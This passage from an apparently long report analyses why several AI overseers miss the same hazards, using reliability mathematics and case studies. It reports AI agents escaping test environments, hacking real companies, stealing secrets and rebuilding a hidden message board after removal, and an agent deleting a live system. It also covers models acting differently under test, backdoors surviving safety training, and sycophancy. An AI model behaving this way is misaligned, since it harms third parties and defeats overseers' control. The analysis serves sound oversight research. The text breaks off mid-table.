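The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The two versions therefore fail independently only if all inputs that ever come up are equally difficult. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers worked entirely separately.

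Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% for independent coins. A tail on one coin is mild evidence that the 60% condition applies, which makes a tail on the other coin more likely.

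The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In another of their examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and even the hardest inputs make only a tenth of programs fail. An average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one version. With this spread of difficulty, it is only about 100 times as reliable. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen versions instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this spread because they had no data to estimate it from.

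The same reasoning applies to detectors of AI hazards. Suppose four detectors each miss 30% of hazards on average. If all hazards are equally hard to notice, all four miss 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of them. If each detector instead misses 10% of one half of the hazards and 50% of the other half, the average is still 30%, but all four miss 0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 3.1%. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the harder half. A miss by one detector makes it more likely that the hazard is a hard one, which raises the chance that the next detector misses it from 30% to 43%.

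This 3.1% is close to the 3.5% from the beta-factor calculation, but the two models' results diverge as the number of detectors grows. With eight detectors, the beta-factor model still gives 3.0%, while the difficulty model gives only 0.2%, because each new detector has an even chance of detecting a hard hazard. Whether more detectors are worth adding therefore depends on why the existing ones fail together, which can't be inferred from their joint failure rate alone. The explanations are hard to separate in practice. When Yang tried to separate them for AI models that judge the actions of other AI agents, difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint failure, depending on how he measured difficulty and defined a miss.

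Using different methods can make simultaneous failure less likely. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* finds this by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop in different ways. An input that is difficult with one method may be easy with another. Suppose two of the four detectors use a method that misses 10% of one half of the hazards and 50% of the other, and the other two use a method with the opposite pattern. Each detector still misses 30% on average, but all four miss any given hazard with probability 0.1² × 0.5² = 0.25%, compared with 0.8% for independent detectors.

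### When acting is costly

By the time responders have to decide, somebody has already recognised the hazard, but stopping it may mean losing a great deal of money or political support. Dung and Mai list unwillingness or inability to pay a "safety tax" among seven conditions that could make many different safety techniques fail at once. The amount responders would lose by acting can take the place of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

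Suppose half of all recognised hazards can be stopped with little disruption, and every responder always acts on them. Stopping the other half would be very disruptive, perhaps because it would delay a major product, and each responder fails to act on 60% of those. The average failure rate is again 30%. Four responders all fail in 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% if every hazard were equally disruptive to stop. With two responders, the figures are 18% and 9%.

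The responders in this calculation decide separately. If some also hold back because of what they expect the others to do (strategic restraint), the correlation could be even stronger.

Response is more correlated than detection in these examples only because the invented response rates (0% and 60%) are further apart than the invented detection rates (10% and 50%). For real overseers, the comparison depends on whether willingness to act varies more between hazards than the ability to notice them does. It might, because stopping a small experiment costs almost nothing, while stopping a company's main product could cost billions of dollars, and everyone involved knows the difference. But the ability to notice may also vary widely, since some hazards are obvious to any tester and others may be invisible to all of them, so the argument is far from conclusive.

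The remedy is similar to the one for detectors. A new responder helps most if the actions that would hurt its interests differ from those that would hurt the existing responders. For example, a court loses no revenue when a release is late, although it may have other reasons to hesitate.

### The price of acting on any one alarm

The calculations so far count an alarm from any single detector as a detection. This rule keeps misses low but produces many false alarms because, as Yang notes, a miss requires every layer to fail, while a false alarm needs only one to go off.

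Suppose four independent detectors each miss 30% of real hazards and falsely flag 5% of harmless systems. Their joint miss and false alarm rates depend on how many of them must agree before anyone acts.

| Alarms required, out of four | Hazards missed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| Two | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Three | 34.8% | 0.05% |

Requiring two alarms before acting leads to ten times as many misses as acting on one, but only a thirteenth as many false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common real hazards are. If 10 of every 1,000 systems are hazardous, acting on one alarm would stop nearly all 10, along with about 184 harmless ones. Requiring two would stop about 9 hazardous systems and 14 harmless ones. For a hazard that could kill many people, 184 needless delays might be acceptable. Companies that were repeatedly delayed would probably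 disagree, and might press for weaker rules.

Frequent false alarms could also make responders less willing to act on real ones. With the response figures from the main example, a two-alarm rule lets 22.3% of hazards through in total. A one-alarm rule lets fewer through if responders stay equally willing to act. But if false alarms raised the joint response failure rate from 15.2% to more than 21.7%, the one-alarm rule would let more hazards through than the two-alarm rule, despite its much lower miss rate.

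The number of alarms the rule requires matters less when detectors can fail from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the common-cause term in the beta-factor model is the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three. Likewise, if a shared cause makes all four detectors miss the same 3% of hazards, those hazards get through however many alarms the rule requires.

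Majority voting can also backfire on very difficult hazards. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding versions can make a voting system worse if some inputs defeat more than half of the possible versions. If a hazard fools 60% of possible detectors, one randomly chosen detector misses it 60% of the time, but a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and a larger committee would do worse. Adding detectors never increases the misses under a one-alarm rule.

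### Hazards that are hard to see and hard to act on

The two-stage formula multiplies (1 − D) by R, which assumes that a hazard's chance of being noticed is independent of the responders' chance of acting on it. That assumption may be wrong, because a faint hazard, with ambiguous test results and no visible harm yet, is hard to notice and also gives responders little evidence to justify an expensive decision.

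Suppose half of the hazards have a 50% miss rate per detector, and each responder also fails to act on these hazards 60% of the time. The other half have a 10% miss rate and always prompt action. With four detectors and two responders, 20.0% of all hazards get through. The figure would be 20.6% if detection difficulty and response failure were unrelated. The total is slightly lower here because some of the hazards that detectors miss are ones that responders would have failed to stop anyway. Nearly all the failures are in the hard-to-detect half, of which 40% get through. Perfect detection would reduce total failure by 2.0 percentage points instead of 2.6, because the hazards it newly reveals are the ones responders are least likely to stop.

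Responders may also be more likely to act when more detectors raise an alarm, whereas in the formula they are as likely to act on one detector's warning as on four. If they dismiss any warning that only one detector raises, they are in effect using the two-alarm rule. With the independent detectors from the previous table, 7.6% of hazards set off exactly one alarm, and all of those would get through. Extra detectors would then help more than the formula implies, because a second warning could lead responders to stop a hazard they would otherwise ignore.

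The formula also leaves out time. Late detection leaves less time to respond, so *r* depends on how early a hazard is detected. A regulator that needs thirty days to respond might fail on a tenth of the hazards it hears about two months ahead and on every hazard it hears about a week ahead. If all the detectors tend to notice the same hazards late, several slow responders will fail together on those hazards, even if each is willing to act.

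## Why several overseers miss the same hazard

So far, a number in a formula has represented the shared cause of missed hazards. In practice, the simplest shared cause is that the overseers all rely on the same evidence.

### Evidence from the developer

Much of the evidence that an AI system is misbehaving is stored on its developer's computers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect a system operating outside human control. They conclude that many of the most revealing traces, such as developers' internal logs, are proprietary.

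An evaluator, a government institute and a regulator may all request the same logs. If the logging software skipped an event, or an engineer removed an entry that looked harmless, all three will miss it, however carefully they read.

Developers also decide which events are worth reporting. In late July 2026, Google learned that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies during a security test in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google didn't think the breaches warranted public disclosure because they had done no harm. It told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, but confirmed the breaches publicly only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Three other developers had disclosed similar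 breaches by early August, so outsiders would have learned more from Google's case alongside those three than from Google's case alone.

### One contractor, four developers

Google had hired an outside company, Irregular, to run the test. Irregular measures how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and it also works for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Models from all four developers have broken into real systems during its tests.

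The usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into an invented organisation's systems and retrieve some information. The test computers were meant to have no open path to the internet, but a configuration error left one. In Gemini's case, the invented company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's network. In two other runs, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes a similar mix-up at OpenAI, where a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

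The breaches by Anthropic's Claude models are part of the same series. Anthropic says all three incidents involved Irregular's test environment. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

Nobody noticed these breaches quickly. The earliest one at Anthropic took place in April, according to The State of AI. Anthropic found it about three months later, after OpenAI disclosed a separate intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face on 21 July and Anthropic decided to review its own old tests. Irregular told Google about the May breaches two to three months after they happened. Irregular also told Meta, but Meta's first statement gave no date for the breach, so the delay there is unclear. In a statement in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked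 Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

The configuration error caused the breaches, but it doesn't explain why everyone missed them. Three parties could have noticed each one: Irregular, which ran the environment; the developer, which could examine the records of its model's behaviour; and the victim. In Anthropic's case, two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Hamit reports that Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords and exposed credentials. An organisation that leaves such openings may also be slow to spot an intruder, so the easiest victims for an AI system to break into may also be the least likely to raise the alarm.

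The four developers' cases mostly reflect one contractor's error, so they are better evidence of the effects of sharing a contractor than four separate pieces of evidence that AI testing is unsafe. All four developers relied on Irregular to keep the tests isolated, so a mistake that might have affected one of them affected them all. Sharing a contractor also had one advantage, because Irregular could warn all its customers at once when it understood the problem. Four separate contractors would each have had to find their own mistakes.

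### Looking for the wrong thing

Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that six of them were affected, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 15,400 to have a 50% chance.

Once Anthropic looked specifically for internet access, it found the breaches and published an account of them within nine days. The records had been available for months, but Irregular and its customers assumed the environment was sealed, so they had little reason to search for connections to the outside.

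Overseers can also share a broader assumption that the most important time to look for hazards is before release. Bollinger and colleagues find that safety work concentrates on laboratory tests, leaving a gap once a system is running inside an organisation with older software and staff who don't fully understand it. They cite an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Anyone testing the agent in a laboratory without that live system could easily have missed the problem. Their interviews also suggest that operators check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. If this happens at many organisations that use the same agent, their attention will weaken at about the same time.

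Overseers who rely on tests also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Dung and Mai discuss two ways this could be false. A model might deliberately appear safe until people can no longer stop it, though Dung and Mai consider the evidence for this tentative. Its training might also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard safety methods together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. Any number of evaluators could test such a model without the trigger and all miss the behaviour.

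The Irregular incidents show how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic said that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise, while Google said that Gemini stopped after identifying its targets as real. If Google's account is right, recognising that the targets were real made Gemini act more safely. But a model that can tell a test from real use could also behave better in the test, and then every evaluator would get the same misleading result.

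### Monitors built on similar models

Developers increasingly use language models to check the work of other models, because human checking is slow and expensive. Those models may share blind spots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

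The 60% figure measures how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it is not a beta factor. If a monitor only has to say whether an action is safe, there is only one wrong answer, so any two monitors that err on the same action must agree. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure is more useful when one model grades another without an answer key, because the grader will accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that every grader they tested tended to overrate models less accurate than itself.

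Their simulation of hiring more closely resembles a set of separate institutions. Up to twenty firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would have failed to get an interview anywhere. With language models, about 20% did. Shared error accounts for only part of the difference, because some applicants were less suitable and the firms should have agreed about them.

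Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that is easier to relate to joint failure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. The measure is the share of the remaining agreement that they actually achieve:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

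If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refine this measure to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The researchers also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others. Graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model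 had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Both studies mostly use exam questions, and their models are old by 2026 standards. Yang's October 2026 study is closer to real monitoring. He collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a good monitor should block. He had four language models judge each action, and also checked each one against 174 fixed rules that search the text for dangerous patterns without using a language model.

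Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 6 in common. They had 29 in common, about half of each judge's misses. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges had only 7 misses in common, close to the 8 expected under independence.

Buying judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were together equivalent to 1.3 or 1.4 independent layers, depending on whether a request for human review counts as a miss. Improving an existing layer didn't always help either. Adding a set of rules to the rule-based layer cut that layer's misses by a fifth, but it stopped none of the actions that any panel of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught every additional action the new rules caught.

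Fixed rules and language models may not fail independently in general. Yang's data were too sparse to establish independence, and on another team's collection of risky computer code, the rules and the language-model judges failed together more often than chance would predict. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Nobody in the experiment was adapting their actions to get past the checks, as a real attacker would.

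None of these experiments included an institution, or even a human reviewer working alongside the models. Two agencies that use similar language models as monitors would probably miss some of the same hazards, but their staff might catch different ones. The agencies might also share causes of failure that no experiment on models can reveal, such as reliance on the same contractor.

### What carries over from alignment techniques

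Dung and Mai use argument instead of measurement. They take seven techniques for making AI systems safe and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The next table gives the counts. A range means that they consider a technique's case unclear, or that their table and text are inconsistent about it.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Safety training generalises dangerously to new situations | 6 |
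| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 4–5 |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be safe | 4–5 |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 |
| Checking a task isn't much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3–5 |
| Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax" | 2–3 |

The overlap is greatest among the cheapest techniques. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI model and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share five of the seven weaknesses. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, has only two, but one of them, dangerous generalisation, affects almost all the other techniques.

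These counts can't be used as correlations. The table lists a weakness whenever the chance of failure is more than negligible, so two techniques that share a weakness could still fail at very different rates. Dung and Mai also leave out safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions partly because these methods work so differently.

Some of the conditions would affect oversight bodies similarly. A sudden jump in capability could make every evaluator's tests out of date at once. If checking a piece of advanced research is nearly as hard as doing it, a developer's reviewers and a regulator's will both struggle. A model that pretends to be safe could mislead anyone who judges it by its behaviour. But collusion between AI systems matters mainly to overseers who use AI monitors, and the safety tax is more a reason for failing to act on a hazard than for missing it.

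Unlike training techniques, oversight bodies can have entirely separate sources of information. Several techniques applied to one model all have to work on that model, whereas a regulator can talk to the company whose servers the model broke into.

### Overseers with their own evidence

Victims can read their own records without a developer's permission. They are far from reliable at detecting intrusions, as Anthropic's case shows, but Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A victim may also detect a break-in without realising that an AI system was responsible.

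Outside researchers can use open-source intelligence, evidence gathered from publicly available material. Bollinger and colleagues recommend three methods that do not depend on the developer's cooperation. Researchers can read conversations with AI systems that users post online, search public internet records for unexpected connections or copies of a system, and compare what a system reports to its operators with what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has used the first method to document hundreds of incidents.

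The second method might catch the hypothetical server agent from the start of this report, which leaves copies of itself running on rented machines. But Bollinger and colleagues rate the method as hard to carry out unless a regulator can obtain non-public data. They conclude that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they haven't tested their methods on a confirmed case. Systems that run entirely on a user's own computers leave even fewer traces for outsiders to find.

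Cloud providers may have a better view, because advanced models need so much computing power that most of their activity passes through a few large providers. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to detect a problem from outside. But the providers don't currently monitor for AI safety risks, and not all of them are independent. Google, for example, both develops models and rents out computing power.

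Journalists brought two of the Irregular cases to public attention. The Wall Street Journal's questions led Google to confirm one, and The Information was the first to report the other, Meta's breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), The Information relied on unnamed sources for details missing from Meta's statement, including the claim that the model had altered the victim's systems. Both developers already knew about the breaches, so the reporters informed other overseers but weren't the first to detect them.

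A whistleblowing employee can reveal a hazard that the developer has decided not to disclose, but usually sees the same logs and test results as the developer's managers. If those records show no sign of the hazard, the employee is likely to miss it too.

| Who might notice | Source of evidence | How it depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own systems | Hardly at all |
| Open-source researcher | Users' conversations and public records | Little, but internal logs are out of reach |
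| Cloud provider | Network traffic and billing | Little, unless it is also the developer |
| Whistleblower | The developer's internal records | For the evidence, but not for permission to disclose it |
| Hired evaluator | The developer's model, often in a contractor's test environment | For access, and often for permission to publish |

The most independent channels also tend to detect hazards late. A victim has nothing to detect until a system attacks, and users can't post conversations with a model before they have access to it. If a hazard exists only inside a developer's laboratory, the people most likely to notice it are the developer's staff and hired evaluators, who are also the most likely to share the developer's evidence and assumptions.

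## Warnings that were seen but did not stop the activity

A developer's staff can notice a hazard before anyone outside does, but someone still has to work out what the signal means, judge how serious it is and tell a person who can halt the activity. The driver cards in Westinghouse reactors do a simple version of this job when they carry the shutdown signal from the logic to the breakers. People are less predictable than circuit boards, because two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same alert matters.

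### Diagnosis and action

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes when running dangerous equipment. It often divides a task into diagnosis (understanding the situation and deciding what to do) and action (carrying out the decision). *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one version. An analyst starts by assuming that a control-room crew gets the diagnosis wrong one time in a hundred and the action wrong one time in a thousand, then multiplies these rates to suit the circumstances. If the crew has barely enough time, the diagnosis error rate rises tenfold, to 10%. If no written procedure covers the situation, it rises fiftyfold, to 50%.

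These figures rest partly on expert judgement and concern trained reactor crews, so they don't measure how often staff at an AI company misread an alert. They suggest that diagnosis deserves at least as much attention as action. AI staff often face behaviour that nobody has seen before, and Somani and colleagues found that clear emergency thresholds are lacking, which puts these staff close to the case with no written procedure.

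A diagnosis failure usually corresponds to an escalation failure in which a layer misjudges a signal. An engineer who understands the signal but tells the wrong person has made a mistake in action, but this is still an escalation failure as this report uses the term. The method does not easily fit a manager who understands the danger and decides to carry on, because it deals with mistakes rather than reluctance to stop.

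### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well AI agents can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". These are different failures, and only the dates show when each occurred. The table draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

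| Date (2026) | What people knew | What they did | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued, and leaders handling the July incident didn't know its significance | Escalation failure |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert about network scanning to ExploitGym agents, and saw that they were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop | Escalation failure |
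| 5 July | After an outage and an alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline that day and withdrew the agents' credentials | Detection and a quick response, but an escalation failure over the wider danger |
| 7 July | OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem | It resumed its cybersecurity tests | Result of the misjudgement on 5 July |
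| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents were back on the internet and, from 11 July, inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing | Detection failure at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's tools picked up signs of an intruder but rated the alert too low | Its security team cut the intruder off on 13 July | Escalation failure, then response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI's detection failure continues |
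| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious internal activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 | Detection, then a slow response |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely | Response |

By 27 June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of its existence and significance on 5 July.

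Both warnings left time to respond. The team's sighting in late May came about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. One possible reason is that the agents' task was to attack software, so network scanning may have looked normal.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had then restarted it without a better understanding of the problem. OpenAI did interrupt its tests after the July outage, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Acting on the late May sighting might have made more difference. The model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that training also reinforced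 a related kind of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. If the team's observation had reached the right people in May, they could have changed the training as well as the test environment.

The response on 5 July was fast, but it did not stop the activity. Responders closed the security gap they had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents recreated the board two days later by a completely different mechanism. The responders had repaired one weakness without recognising that the agents would look for others.

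The clearest candidate for a response failure is the delay on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the test. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. OpenAI doesn't say when responders recognised the danger, so they may have spent part of the delay diagnosing the problem. But the company is now developing a tool that would let responders halt tests "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that stopping them was also slow. The incident therefore contains failures at all three stages, although the response failure is the least certain. The response failure also did the least harm outside the company, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

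OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, some time before its wider pauses of August and September.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face used language models to pick out real threats from its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the compromise by combining several signals. The attack took place largely over a weekend. The disclosure also lists an improvement made afterwards, so that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

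Two second-hand accounts disagree about what went wrong. The IT firm noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says that several security tools produced signals but that nobody combined them while the attack was running. Miggo, a security vendor, says that the tools combined the signals correctly. Both agree that the resulting alert had too low a priority, and Miggo adds that it therefore didn't page the on-call team. Both accounts describe an escalation failure, although software made the first misjudgement. CyberScoop says that detection worked but came too late, which leaves out the failure to escalate.

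The delay mattered because the agents worked quickly. According to noze, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, and 44% of these fell on Saturday 11 July. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early that morning, and the last recorded action came about 58 hours later. A response on Saturday could probably have prevented much of the intrusion. The damage to customers was still fairly limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, apparently all connected with the test.

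Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it couldn't stop them from running. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face partly by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in to its own systems.

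OpenAI's escalation failures also limited outside oversight, because leaders who didn't know about the message board couldn't have told a government institute or regulator about it. One misjudgement by a developer's on-call staff can therefore leave every outside layer unaware of the same hazard. Each of those layers would then have a detection failure caused by the same escalation failure inside the developer.

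### The limits of the outside inquiry

At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company examining the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

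Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents, not how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. They give the official range as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The late May sighting fell outside both ranges. The 27 June alert fell inside the wider one, but the inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and checking the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say it made no important redactions beyond those they point out.

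The outside reviewers also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. The evidence for OpenAI's escalation failures comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had reasons to present itself well, so its admission about the on-call advice is probably more reliable evidence than its silence about the reasons for that advice. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

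### Changing the default

OpenAI plans to fix escalation as well as detection. It is extending software that monitors models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The company expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on automatic shutdown if nobody answers, and plans to specify who may decide to pause, isolate or restart a system.

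Under the new 30-minute rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. They would pause a test even if they only half understood an alert, which is useful when an agent behaves in a way that no procedure describes. The drawback is that false alarms would interrupt tests more often.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but this incident is an easy test because the company used hindsight from investigating it to improve its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour. A page alone wouldn't have been enough. The security tool alerted responders on 27 June, and they correctly traced the alert to its source, but that did not stop the activity.

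### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they expressed anger or considered acting on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its decision to release it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

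OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, so this part of the case is a detection failure. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

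Unlike the late May sighting at OpenAI, the testers' doubts reached the people who had the authority and time to delay the release. Those people may also have had a commercial reason not to delay, but they don't seem to have recognised a hazard. They weighed a vague complaint against good numbers and gave the complaint too little weight, which makes this case an escalation failure. A critic could reasonably argue that an expert's doubt about a product with hundreds of millions of users is reason enough to wait, and that this was therefore a response failure through lack of will.

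OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the third case, OpenAI had much more specific information. In June 2025, its automated tools and human reviewers identified a ChatGPT account whose user had described violent scenarios. The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police. Its policy then was to contact the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and it decided that the account didn't meet this standard. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the matter and that some wanted to alert the police.

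In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then gave the police information about the account. It later changed its criteria for reporting accounts and said it would have reported this one under the new criteria.

OpenAI detected the misuse of ChatGPT and responded with a ban, but a ban could do little to prevent an attack on people. The police might have intervened, and OpenAI could have sent them the information it had, but it judged the information not serious enough. This was an escalation failure in relation to the attack, though not in relation to the misuse.

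Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police would have had about eight months, but they would also have needed grounds to act. A lower threshold for reporting would have drawbacks too, since many people write violent fiction or express anger without planning to hurt anyone, and reporting them would expose their private conversations to the police. The employees who decided against a report didn't know whether this user was planning to hurt anyone.

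### A rule for ambiguous cases

These cases are hard to classify because knowing the outcome makes the warning look clearer than it was. A consistent way to classify them is by what information the layer had, when it had it, and what it could have done then.

The first two answers decide the category. A case is a detection failure if there was no usable signal within the response window, an escalation failure if the signal was not recognized or not handed over, and a response failure if it was recognized but no one acted in time. The last question prevents unfair coding. An evaluator that can only write reports has done all it can once it promptly writes one, so any later failure belongs to whoever received the report.

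Only evidence from the time should count as showing that someone knew of the danger. A June 2025 message that read "this person may be about to attack somebody" would show recognition, but a 2026 statement that the signs were obvious would not.

The classification depends on what counts as one layer. If OpenAI is a single layer, it knew about the message board in late May. If its incident leaders are a separate layer, they had no signal about the board on 5 July, so they had a detection failure, caused by colleagues not passing on what they had seen. Smaller units are more useful for questions about repairs inside a company, but the classifications here treat the whole company as one layer because that is better for comparing companies and regulators.

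The alert of 27 June is still hard to classify, even with the rule. Two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to reach other systems, and they could at least have advised a halt. It is less clear what they thought the activity meant. Without evidence that they saw a danger and accepted it, escalation is the better label. An email in which they wrote "this is dangerous, but we need the results" would change the label to response failure.

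### Where to count escalation failures

Many discussions of oversight use only two categories of failure, so escalation failures end up in one or the other. The three cases contain nine failures, if OpenAI's failure to notice the attack counts once.

- The detection failures are OpenAI's failure to notice the attack from 8 July and the missing test for sycophancy.
- The escalation failures are the late May sighting, the advice of 27 June, the misjudgement of 5 July, Hugging Face's low-priority alert, the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and the Tumbler Ridge decision.
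- The response failure is the slow shutdown on 19 July.

| Treatment of the six escalation failures | Detection | Escalation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
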